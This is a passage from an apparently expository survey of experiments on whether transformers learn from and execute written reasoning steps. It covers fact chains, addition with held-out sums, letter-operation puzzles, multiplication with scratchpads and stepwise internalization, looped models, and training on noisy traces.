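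This can't be the whole explanation, because on new chains of familiar facts, wrong links in 5 percent of the training chains did far more harm than wrong answers in 40 percent. Yao and colleagues traced one wrong link, which the model wrote for a question beginning with entity 1567 and relation 32, to a corrupted training chain. That chain had the same beginning and the same wrong link, but a different second relation. When the researchers tested the single fact alone, the model still ranked the correct entity first. When a second relation followed, it ranked the corrupted one higher. One bad link can therefore affect every chain that starts the same way, and the second step then looks up a fact about the wrong entity.

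The middle column also tests for the direct route, because every answer in that training data was correct. A model that ignored the link could have learned from those answers and kept its accuracy. These models didn't, but they had little chance to, because direct answers take a long time to learn even for familiar facts.

A pretrained model was much less sensitive to errors in the steps it was trained on. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions to math problems, after corrupting the calculations by changing results or skipping steps. At the highest noise setting, the model's score on grade-school problems fell only from 69.4 to 68.8 percent. They attribute the small drop to the corrupted solutions keeping their overall pattern, but the model may also have relied on arithmetic it knew before the fine-tuning.

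### What 47 + 48 requires

No step was missing in that artificial world. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed some steps from training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70 percent of these sums, the model got all the others right. They then removed the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60 and trained on the rest.

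A model trained on answers alone got the sums near the edge of the held-out block right but failed on those in the middle. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, because the model seems to need similar sums in its training data. They contrast it with rule-based reasoning, which shouldn't depend on which sums the experimenter leaves out.

After training on a scratchpad, the failures instead formed two triangles, with their long edges along the lines where a column begins to produce a carry. One failure was 47 + 48, where the model has to add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Hu and colleagues call a basic piece of knowledge like 4 + 4 + 1 a unit rule. A training sum could teach this rule only if both numbers were in the forties, and all of those sums were in the block missing from training. The units column can't teach it, because nothing carries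 into that column.

The model got 42 + 43 right. This sum needs 4 + 4 without a carry, which the training data never showed in the tens column but often showed in the units column, as in 14 + 24. So the model could apply a rule in a column where it had never practiced that rule. But it failed at 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1, another rule the training data never showed in the tens column. Hu and colleagues attribute this failure to the carry into the hundreds, since no training sum added 5 and 5 in the tens column.

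Of the 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, removing the block eliminates only four: 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 and 5 + 5, each with a carry of 1. The training data still contained the other 96 combinations with a carry, and in all of them the carry adds one to the column. A model that had learned this rule could have worked out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4. The scratchpad model apparently learned each combination separately, which is nearly pure pattern recall. Hu and colleagues connect this with evidence that transformers multiply by matching fragments of familiar calculations.

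Missing rules don't explain every error. When the block was only 10 wide, each unit rule still appeared somewhere in the training data. GPT-2 trained on answers made no errors on this smaller block, but the scratchpad models did.

Hu and colleagues conclude that even a scratchpad doesn't teach rule-based reasoning, but their own definition makes this less clear. They count a model as rule-based if it needs a finite number of unit rules and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Two hundred combinations meet that condition, and the random split did cover them. By this standard, the scratchpad model used a rule-based method with four of its rules missing. It still couldn't fill those gaps, which a person who understood carrying would have done automatically.

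Their proposed remedy is to state the rules by putting a short program for addition in the question and training models to quote each line as they carry it out, including the line that adds two digits and the carry. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40 percent for an ordinary scratchpad. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to exceed 95 percent on twelve digits. When the models failed, they had usually chosen the right line of the program but made a mistake carrying it out, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. This remedy addresses length, though, and the results don't show whether it would help with a missing column sum.

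### Letter puzzles with one pair left out

The most pessimistic conclusion comes from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each question asks for two operations in a row. The model writes the string after the first, together with the operation still to do, and then the answer:

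```
question:  A P P L  F1 F2
trace:     N C C Y  F2
answer:    C C Y N
```

Two operations make four ordered pairs. Models were perfect on the pairs they had trained on. Models trained on three pairs got 0.01 percent right on the fourth, and models trained on only one pair had zero accuracy on pairs with a new operation.

In the test on the fourth pair, the traces show that the intermediate string was correct every time, so the errors came in the second step. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on F1 followed by F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, the model correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote F2 in place of the second F1. Its answer, HFCU, is the correct result of applying F2 to UHFC, so the model chose the wrong second operation but carried it out correctly.

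The 0.01 percent success rate also fits this account. For a few strings, such as ANAN, the two operations have the same effect, so choosing the wrong one still gives the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006 percent. Zhao and colleagues confirm that no successes remain when these strings are excluded.

The training data made this mistake easy to learn. If a model trains on every pair except F1 followed by F1, then F2 always comes next when F1 comes first. The model can get those training examples right by always writing F2 after F1, without reading the second operation. This is pattern recall, but it affects only the choice of the next step.

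In a further test, models trained on F1 followed by F2 got every answer right when the question reversed the order, although none of their traces were correct. The direct route isn't needed to explain this, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. A model that always does F1 first will reach the right answer through the steps it writes. Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string. Its order relative to F2 does matter, and both the traces and the answers were wrong every time.

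Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings were perfect at that length but scored zero on strings of two, three, five or six letters, often because they still produced four letters. Models trained on a single number of operations also failed on any other number. Abbe and colleagues saw the same failure in a model trained only on six-step walks. Zhao and colleagues' models didn't improve when every string was padded to the same total length, but they did when texts were packed together so that their effective length varied.

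Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that works on problems close to the training data and fails beyond them. They found that adding previously unseen combinations to the training data, in a proportion of 0.00015, quickly fixed the failure. They see this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. The result could equally mean that the models could already perform the operations and needed only a few examples to learn to read the second instruction.

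### Objections to the "mirage"

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to the paper, Goedecke doubts that we can learn much about reasoning from the letter puzzles. He argues that following a fixed procedure is computation, while reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing course, as a model does when it writes "wait". He also thinks a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small, and objects that the paper never compares the models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

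The objection about size is now weaker. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two pretrained models fine-tuned on the puzzles. On the fourth pair, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent. Both were perfect on questions with two operations, but neither got above 0.3 percent on questions with one or three. They were also sensitive to the form of the question. Random edits to 5 percent of it lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy to 32 percent and Qwen3-14B's to 10 percent.

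Goedecke's distinction between computation and reasoning is more useful than the comparison with people, which bears on the word "mirage" but hardly on what these models learned. Because the puzzles use a fixed procedure, they are a fair test of whether a model executes its steps. They provide little evidence about models that can notice a mistake and go back, because the training data contained no examples of this.

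### How much variety the training needs

The results are compatible because the models had learned different things before the test. The chain model had learned every fact and had practiced passing a link from one fact to the next hundreds of thousands of times. One step the addition model needed was missing from its training. The letter model had learned both operations, but nothing required it to read the second one in the questions that mattered.

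If that explanation is right, the letter model's failure should disappear when training includes more operations in more varied combinations. Ramesh and colleagues found something close to this in models that applied up to five operations in a row to a string of six symbols. Each operation replaced every symbol according to a fixed table, and each of the five steps used one of four operations or none, giving 3,125 possible combinations. Models that wrote out every intermediate string got almost all the combinations right after training on only 30 to 100 of them. Models trained on answers alone failed even after training on 2,000.

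Models trained on each operation only by itself, however, couldn't combine them. Models trained with an operation always in the same position failed when it appeared elsewhere, unless the training data also included some combinations in a different order. Even 100 of these combinations led to only limited success.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured this dependence. For questions with k operations, they define the shift in position between training and test as

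$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,\hat P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

where T_j is the operation in place j, P̂ is how often each operation occurs there, and D_KL measures how far the test frequencies depart from the training ones. When they divided the combinations at random, so that each operation appeared about equally often in every place, models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect on unseen combinations. This was true even for pairs, so leaving out a pair needn't be fatal when each operation has several possible successors in training. As D_pos increased, accuracy fell steadily. These models also did well only when the number of operations was close to the number in training.

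Models trained only on answers scored exactly zero on the same random divisions when every combination had a different overall effect. Where they succeeded, a training combination usually had the same effect as the test one. For example, finding a string's most frequent letter gives the same result whether or not the string is sorted first. In tests with more varied operations, their accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 percent as more test combinations had the same effect as one seen in training. A benchmark that counts any new sequence of operations as a new problem can therefore make answer-only training look better than it is.

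Of these experiments, only the one on addition tests whether a model can derive a missing step from others. A model can't work out the capital of Peru from other facts, or an entry in a random table from the remaining entries. It could have worked out 4 + 4 + 1 from other steps, but training on correct scratchpads didn't teach it to.

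## Multiplication, with the written steps and after their removal

Long multiplication requires only single-digit products, sums and carries, but it requires many of them, and later steps depend on earlier ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it to argue that models trained on written steps mostly match fragments of calculations in their training data.

They represent a calculation as a computation graph, in which every value the algorithm produces is a node and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Seven times nine gives 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carry of 6. Seven times four plus the carry gives 34, and putting the written 3 after it gives 343. A scratchpad is this graph written out one node at a time.

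Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads for multiplication problems of up to three digits by two digits. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Forty passes through the training data, at a cost of $40,000, didn't help.

To explain this, they took each value the model wrote, together with all the earlier values it depended on, and checked whether the same piece of graph occurred in training. Matches were much more common when the final answer was right. This suggests pattern recall, but the difference would partly arise even if the model executed its steps and sometimes made mistakes, because a piece that contains an arithmetic mistake can't match anything in a training set of correct scratchpads.

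Dziri and colleagues' count of errors is stronger evidence. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed a scratchpad with at least one error. They suggest that the model may have seen many of these products with their answers in pretraining. Some of the errors may be formatting mistakes, since the count includes any written value that does not appear in the correct computation graph.

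These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models, such as those of Hou and colleagues, have learned to multiply numbers longer than those they trained on. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports on models trained on products of up to ten digits by ten. The models that did best on longer numbers combined a scratchpad with position coupling, which gives digits with the same place value the same position number. Models that used the scratchpad with other position schemes had limited success, at around 12 digits by 12. Position coupling without the scratchpad extrapolated weakly, and only when one number was short.

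Dziri and colleagues also prove that independent errors compound over a long calculation, but the proof doesn't establish how small training can make the error per step.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

All of these scratchpad models still write their steps at test time. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to move the computation inside the network. Chain of thought (CoT) is a common name for written steps, and a model that uses implicit CoT learns from such steps but answers without them. Their method, stepwise internalization, first trains a model on full scratchpads and then deletes tokens from the start of the scratchpad as training continues.

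For 14 × 52, the scratchpad would contain the partial products 14 × 2 = 28 and 14 × 50 = 700. Every number is written backwards, so that the model produces the lowest digit first:

```
stage 0:  4 1 × 2 5 =  8 2 + 0 0 7  =  8 2 7
stage 1:  4 1 × 2 5 =    2 + 0 0 7  =  8 2 7
stage 2:  4 1 × 2 5 =      + 0 0 7  =  8 2 7
stage 3:  4 1 × 2 5 =        0 0 7  =  8 2 7
stage 4:  4 1 × 2 5 =          0 7  =  8 2 7
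stage 5:  4 1 × 2 5 =            7  =  8 2 7
stage 6:  4 1 × 2 5 =               =  8 2 7
```

If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the scratchpad tokens and y is the answer, then training with the first s tokens deleted minimizes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

At stage 6, the loss is the same as in training on answers alone, and only the model's starting weights differ. In the actual experiments, s grew by eight tokens with each pass through the data.

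Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained 12-layer model, on 808,000 problems of each size. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratchpad kept | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scratchpad gradually deleted | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a network to predict the hidden activations of another model that wrote out its steps. The network reached 97 percent accuracy when multiplying four-digit numbers but only 10 percent with five-digit numbers.

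Training on answers alone can work under other conditions. Deng and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that got 90 percent of five-digit products right without steps, and a GPT-2 Small that learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. So written steps are one of several ways to make the task learnable. The table doesn't measure length generalization, because the training and test problems had the same number of digits.

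The procedure is fragile. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight made training fail on seven-digit numbers. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seed, one failed. With 11-digit numbers, the model never learned to multiply without any steps, though it kept an accuracy above 70 percent with some of them deleted. Deleting from the end of the scratchpad worked much worse than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because late steps depend on earlier ones, so the network can compute the deleted late steps only in the few positions between the remaining scratchpad and the answer. On grade-school word problems, the method raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 38 to 51 percent, compared with 68 percent when the model wrote out its steps.

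Training with the full scratchpad had not taught these models to do the computation internally. The loss rose significantly each time a few tokens were deleted, and on seven-digit numbers the accuracy briefly fell to zero before it recovered. The unfamiliar format may explain part of this, but the models also needed a long period of retraining to do without their steps. The written steps make the next token easy to predict, so the models had little need to learn the internal computation while the steps were there.

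### Partial products inside the network

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what a model learns when the written steps are removed. They trained a transformer from scratch, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, on 80,800 of the roughly 81 million products of two four-digit numbers. When they gradually deleted the steps during training, the model got every test problem right, so it can't have memorized the answers.

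When trained on answers alone, the same network and a 12-layer one each got about 1 percent right. Deng and colleagues report 29 percent for answer-only training, but they used a pretrained model and ten times as many examples.

To see what the network has to compute, number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. Each digit of the product, c_k, then follows from a running sum:

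$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

where r_k is the carry, and the carry into the first column is zero. For 14 × 52, the running sums are 8, then 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 22, then 1 × 5 plus the carry of 2, which makes 7. The digits from right to left are 8, 2 and 7, so the answer is 728.

Bai and colleagues looked for these quantities in three ways. First, they changed one digit of the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the model trained with gradual deletion, the answer digits depended on the input digits as the arithmetic requires. In the model trained on answers, the middle digits of the product lacked some of these dependencies.

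Second, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to estimate the running sum at each answer position. The estimates were much more accurate for the model trained with deletion.

Third, they traced the model's attention. At each position, a first-layer head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product there. When the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the relevant products. For the hundreds digit, for example, one head attends to the position of b₀, which holds information about a₂b₀, and the position of b₂, which holds information about a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The question's tokens serve as storage, much as filler tokens can.

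This is good evidence that the network computes the product from partial products. It is less direct than the causal tracing Yao and colleagues used on their two-fact model, because a probe shows that a value can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it. Bai and colleagues changed the input digits but didn't alter a stored product to see whether the answer changed.

The internal method also differs from the written one. The scratchpad multiplies the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and adds each result to a running total. The network stores products of single digits and combines them column by column. With only two layers, it couldn't have carried out dozens of written steps in sequence. Training with the scratchpad seems to have helped the network learn a parallel solution that it couldn't learn from answers alone.

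### Why answers alone leave out the middle digits

The model trained on answers quickly learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one, and it later learned the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. About 81 percent of its digits were correct, but hardly any of its complete answers were.

The ends of a product are easier because they depend mostly on a few input digits. Dziri and colleagues had measured this as relative information gain,

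$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit and H(Y | X) is what remains once some input digits X are known. The last digits of the two factors remove all uncertainty about the last digit of the product, but only about 10 percent of the uncertainty about the digit before it. The first digits of the factors remove 79 percent of the uncertainty about the product's first digit.

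Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found a similar order when they trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the last digit early and the others from the front inward. They suggest that training fits the strongest available correlations first, regardless of the order of steps in the usual procedure. The middle digits offer few such correlations, a little like the parity of a hidden set of bits.

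Bai and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding the running sum to the training target. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two second-layer attention heads and penalized its error at every answer digit:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \big(w_h^\top A_h(k) - \hat c_k\big)^2 .$$

Here A_h(k) is the output of head h at the position of digit k, w_h holds the predictor's weights, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. With this loss, the two-layer model reached 99 percent without training on any written steps. So the network was already large enough but had lacked a training signal for the intermediate value. The attention patterns resembled those of the model trained with deletion, although one head attended to all the digits it needed at once. The extra term is specific to multiplication, because the designer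 has to know which intermediate value to supply.

Bai and colleagues attribute the original failure to long-range dependencies, since a middle digit of the answer depends on input digits spread across the question. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of text. Wei arranges the products of individual binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for a single step from numbers of up to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without an error in testing.

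Small transformers also learned the single step perfectly on this grid, but they failed when applying it repeatedly to larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads differently over a larger grid than over those in training. The grid already contains the partial products that Bai and colleagues' transformer had to find, so the result doesn't refute their account of that model. But it does show that perfect accuracy on supervised steps doesn't guarantee that a network can chain them.

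### Shortcuts left by the deleted steps

Two theoretical results explain how gradually deleting the written steps can reach solutions that training on answers alone can't. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, study the parity of k hidden bits, with a scratchpad that multiplies the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one remains. They delete one level of this tree at a time, and each deletion trains one more layer of the network to do that level's multiplications. After log₂ k stages, the network gives the answer in one pass. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the input length, as it does with written steps. The proof uses a simplified transformer and replaces the deleted steps with blank padding, so the network keeps the extra positions for its computation.

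*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer whose written steps are removed one at a time. In its experiments on finite automata with 15 to 25 steps, wide, shallow networks succeeded more often than deep ones with the same number of parameters, and four layers could be enough. This suggests that deletion doesn't simply move each written step into its own layer, since that should favor deeper networks.

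Their models also became less robust as they lost more of their steps, with accuracy falling on sequences of the same length but with a different mix of input symbols. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the parallel shortcuts that Liu and colleagues had described for automata. Models trained this way do compute the answer internally, but their final method can be less general than the one they were first taught.

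### Giving every loop an intermediate target

Another approach avoids such shortcuts by giving the network as many internal steps as the problem has. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, call theirs progress-aligned recurrence. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 24 layers, and turned its middle eight into a loop that can run any number of times. For a problem with d operations, they trained the prediction after loop k to match the correct state after k operations, z_k:

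$$L = \sum_k \mathrm{CE}\big(Q(s_k),\, z_{\min(k,d)}\big).$$

Here s_k is the activations after loop k, Q is the last eight layers, which turn those activations into a prediction, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct output a low probability. Wang and colleagues also rescale the activations after every loop to their size after the first, so that they don't grow or shrink over hundreds of loops. The model writes no intermediate tokens.

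The models had to track five items in five boxes through a series of swaps. After training on at most 32 swaps, the looped models placed all five items correctly in 95.5 percent of 512-swap problems, averaged over six runs. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned to write out every state, was perfect at 32 swaps but scored 35.6 percent at 64 and 0.8 percent at 256 and 512. Guessing would also score 0.8 percent, since five items have 120 possible arrangements.

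This comparison doesn't prove that hidden steps are better than written ones. The written-step model used an ordinary format, without the changes to scratchpads and positions that had made written steps work on long inputs elsewhere. The looped model was also given the number of loops to run, although a version that learned when to stop scored 92.9 percent.

The ablations show more clearly what the supervision contributes. In a one-box version of the task, the models trained on at most 16 moves and were tested on 256, where guessing gives 20 percent accuracy. With a target for every loop but no rescaling, accuracy was 20 percent. With rescaling but only the final answer as a target, it was between 19 and 36 percent. With both, it was 99 or 100 percent in each of three runs. Results were much less consistent for larger models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with averages between 58 and 81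 percent.

The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so Wang and colleagues also used the model's own answers to these shorter problems as targets for the corresponding loops. Trained this way, with correct labels only for final answers, the model reached 85 percent at 256 moves. On a related task, models barely extrapolated when they started from weights that could already solve short sequences in a single pass, because they kept the one-pass solution.

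Supervising hidden states helps much less without a loop. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained ordinary transformers on paper-folding puzzles with one to four folds, with an extra loss for predicting the state after each fold. On puzzles with five to eight folds, the extra loss raised accuracy only from 2.1 to 2.6 percent. Rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, raised it to 65.1 percent alone and to 66.7 percent with the extra loss.

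Looping alone doesn't ensure that a model generalizes to longer sequences either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that looped models extrapolated much better when each operation was a single token than when it was a phrase. Running more loops at test time helped the models handle longer sequences, but they still failed on much longer ones.

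Some looped models that extrapolate may not pass through the expected intermediate states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes models that solved longer problems even though the logit lens could barely recover the correct states in the early loops. On the harder tasks, these states became readable only near the end. The models may hold them in a form that the logit lens can't read, or they may reach the answer another way.

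## Addition with wrong steps, in training and at test time

The multiplication experiments used only correct traces. If a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, wrong steps should make it less accurate. Addition is a good test of this because every digit and carry has a known correct value. Some experimenters have put errors into training traces, and others have taken models trained on correct data and edited the text they read at test time. The results look contradictory at first. Models can learn to add perfectly from scratchpads in which most digits are wrong, yet a model that can solve a sum on its own will often repeat a mistake from a trace it reads.

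### Random digits in the scratchpad

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. One of their scratchpads gives this target for 128 + 367:

```
A->5 , C->1
A->9 , C->0
A->4 , C->0
495
```

A is the digit to write in each column and C is the carry. With correct scratchpads, the model needed only 2,000 examples to get every test sum right. A model that wrote only the answer, in the usual order, still got just above 85 percent of the sums right after 10,000 examples.

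Lee and colleagues then replaced A, C or both with random values but kept the final answer correct. The model still reached full accuracy, though it needed more examples. They conclude that the model can use the information in the steps, but can also gradually learn to add while ignoring noisy steps.

The three versions leave the model different information. Random carries leave the A digits, which are the answer in reverse order, so the model can still copy its answer from the scratchpad. Random A digits leave the correct carries. The scratchpad contains nothing useful only when both are random, and then the model has to get the answer from the question. It could do this directly, or it could use the extra positions as room to compute. The second possibility is plausible because the answer-only model stalled on the same kind of sum.

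The model trained on correct scratchpads learned from fewer examples than the model trained on wrong steps, which suggests that it found a different solution. The success of the model trained on wrong steps is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on correct ones ignored them.

### Static and dynamic noise

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) varied the amount of error in the steps instead of making every step random. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a pretrained model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 sums of numbers with up to ten digits. Each trace lists the values of a column-addition program's variables as the program runs.

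Static noise alters the trace after the program has finished, so an error doesn't affect other steps. Dynamic noise alters a value while the program is running, and the error affects every later step that uses the value. Here is a wrong carry of each kind in 47 + 58, in a shortened version of their format, where "ds" is the column total and "res" is the result so far.

```
correct:  ds=15 res=5 carry=1   ds=10 res=05 carry=1   105
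static:   ds=15 res=5 carry=0   ds=10 res=05 carry=1   105
dynamic:  ds=15 res=5 carry=0   ds=9  res=95 carry=0   95
```

The model still learned to add perfectly when static noise corrupted 70 percent of the digits in every training example, but at 90 percent it learned nothing. Dynamic noise was more harmful, and above an intensity of 50 percent it destroyed performance on every task. Models trained on answers alone were much more sensitive to noise. Their accuracy fell linearly toward zero as the share of noisy examples rose, and the number of wrong digits per example made only a small difference.

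### Why 70 percent is learnable and 90 percent isn't

A model that learns from a scratchpad with 70 percent wrong digits could still be using the scratchpad, because the errors may average out. Training pushes a model's predicted probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. Suppose a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. If p is the share of corrupted digits, the right digit appears with probability 1 − p and each wrong one with probability p/9.

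| Digits corrupted | Right digit appears | Each wrong digit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

When 70 percent of the written digits are wrong, the right digit is still almost four times as common as any single wrong one, so a model that always writes the most probable digit will write the right one. When 90 percent are wrong, all ten digits are equally common and the data no longer favor the right one.

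There is plenty of data to average over. The 20,000 sums contain more than 100,000 columns, so each of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry occurs around 500 times on average. At 70 percent noise, the right digit appears roughly 150 times for each combination, and each wrong digit appears about 40 times.

The calculation depends on how a corrupted digit changes, and Havrilla and Iyer specify only that it flips at random. If the new digit can equal the old one, the right digit appears 37 percent of the time at the lower noise level. At 90 percent noise, it still appears 19 percent of the time, against 9 percent for each wrong digit. Some signal would then remain, and training would have to fail because that signal was too weak for the amount of data. A weak signal probably matters whether or not the new digit can equal the old one, because in a finer sweep accuracy started to collapse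 at around 75 to 80 percent noise.

Averaging over examples deals with errors in the digits the model is learning to predict. But during training the model also reads corrupted digits when it predicts the next one. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that it tolerates these errors by attending to several earlier steps, so that no single one matters much. This is plausible because their format repeats information. For example, the carry from 7 + 8 appears both as the first digit of 15 and as a separate entry. On the first reading of a flip, a written carry of 1 at 70 percent noise is 3.9 times as likely if the true carry is 1 as if it is 0. Two matching entries raise the ratio to about 15. At 90 percent noise, the written carry gives no evidence about the true one. The model could also work out the carry from the question, which contained no noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much it relied on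 the trace.

The same reasoning helps explain why answer-only training is fragile, even though the right digit is in the majority there too. To benefit from averaging, a model has to treat many examples as instances of one rule. Written steps divide each sum into columns, where the same few cases recur constantly. Without the steps, few training sums share all the digits that determine a digit near the front of the answer. The two-fact chains that a few wrong links damaged so badly are similar, since each starting fact occurred in only about seven chains.

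A model that learns despite noise may therefore have recovered the correct steps from the noisy ones. A model couldn't do this with the scratchpads in which Lee and colleagues randomized everything but the answer, or with swapped traces, whose steps belong to another problem. Fully random digits contain no more information than digits with 90 percent corruption, yet the model trained on random digits learned and the other didn't. This is because Lee and colleagues kept the answers correct, while the noise in the other study could apparently fall on any digit of the output, including the answer.

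### What dynamic noise leaves intact

Dynamic noise is harder to explain. Havrilla and Iyer found that models learn less easily from it than from static noise. In the example above, the dynamic trace is wrong about 47 + 58, but each line after the error follows correctly from the lines before it (4 + 5 + 0 does equal 9). In the static trace, the second column contradicts the carry beside it. A model that computes each line only from the written lines should therefore find dynamic noise easier to learn from, if errors are equally frequent.

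They argue that models check the next prediction against earlier correct steps, and that dynamic noise leaves too few of them. If so, the models were comparing several parts of the text, possibly including the question, rather than executing one line at a time from the latest values. But dynamic noise also made some traces much longer, which could have hurt learning by itself. The noise intensities also aren't comparable, because one early dynamic error can make most of the later digits wrong for the original sum.

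Another kind of static noise deletes whole lines. Deleting 75 percent of the lines in every trace lowered accuracy on addition to 60 percent, while deleting all of them, which amounts to training on answers alone, gave 91 percent. When most lines are missing at random, the model can't predict which step comes next and has to make up for different missing steps each time.

Wrong digits harmed performance more on the other tasks, especially where one line of the trace covered a whole calculation. To find the median of a list, the model had to sort the numbers and then, for lists of even length, average the middle two. Under heavy noise, it usually still picked the middle number of an odd-length list but miscalculated the averages for even-length lists. In multiplication and division, most failures came from additions and subtractions that the trace didn't include.

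Havrilla and Iyer also put noisy traces into prompts for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, without training it. Given six correct examples, GPT-4 got 92 percent of ten-digit sums right, but its accuracy fell steadily toward zero as the share of noisy examples rose. It had to work out an unfamiliar procedure from only six examples, which gave errors little chance to average out.

### Changing digits after training

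Training on noisy data produces a different model, a problem that edits at test time avoid. Lee and colleagues gave two models trained on correct sums without a scratchpad two digits of an answer, with errors in those digits, and recorded the third digit each model wrote. One model wrote its answers in the usual order and the other from the last digit to the first.

| Change to the earlier digits | Usual order: exactly right | Reverse order: exactly right | Reverse order: within 1 |
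|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | 49.88% | 81.26% | 100% |
| Second digit off by 1 | 99.85% | 90.47% | 100% |

When a model writes a sum in reverse order, the third digit is the hundreds digit, and the model can infer the carry into it from the tens digit it has just written. For 145 + 253, it should write 8, 9 and 3. If the experimenter changes the 9 to a 0, a model that relies on the written digit will treat 4 + 5 as 10, carry 1 and write 4 instead of 3. A model that uses the direct route will still write 3.

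The pattern of errors suggests that the reverse-order model relies on the preceding digits for the carry, although Lee and colleagues take the 81 percent as a sign that it relies on them less. If the model treats the altered tens digit as correct and assumes the column total closest to what the question allows, an error of 1 changes the carry only when it moves the total from 9 to 10 or back. With random digits, each of those totals occurs about 9.5 percent of the time, and half of the errors at each total go in the direction that changes the carry. The model should therefore be right about 90.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the measured figure. For random replacements, the same rule predicts about 79 percent, close to the measured 81.

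Every answer was also within 1 of the correct digit. We would expect this if the model adds the two hundreds digits from the question and takes only the carry from its own text, as column addition requires. This evidence is indirect, but it is some of the clearest that a model with no explicit scratchpad executes steps.

The other model's errors need a different explanation. It writes the answer in the usual order, so the third digit is the units digit, which depends only on the two units digits in the question. Replacing the earlier digits with random ones still halved accuracy. The model may have failed because the text was unfamiliar, since answers that start with random digits never occur in correct training data. A large effect from an edit therefore doesn't prove that the altered step was part of a sensible calculation.

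### Replaying one checkpoint's reasoning to another

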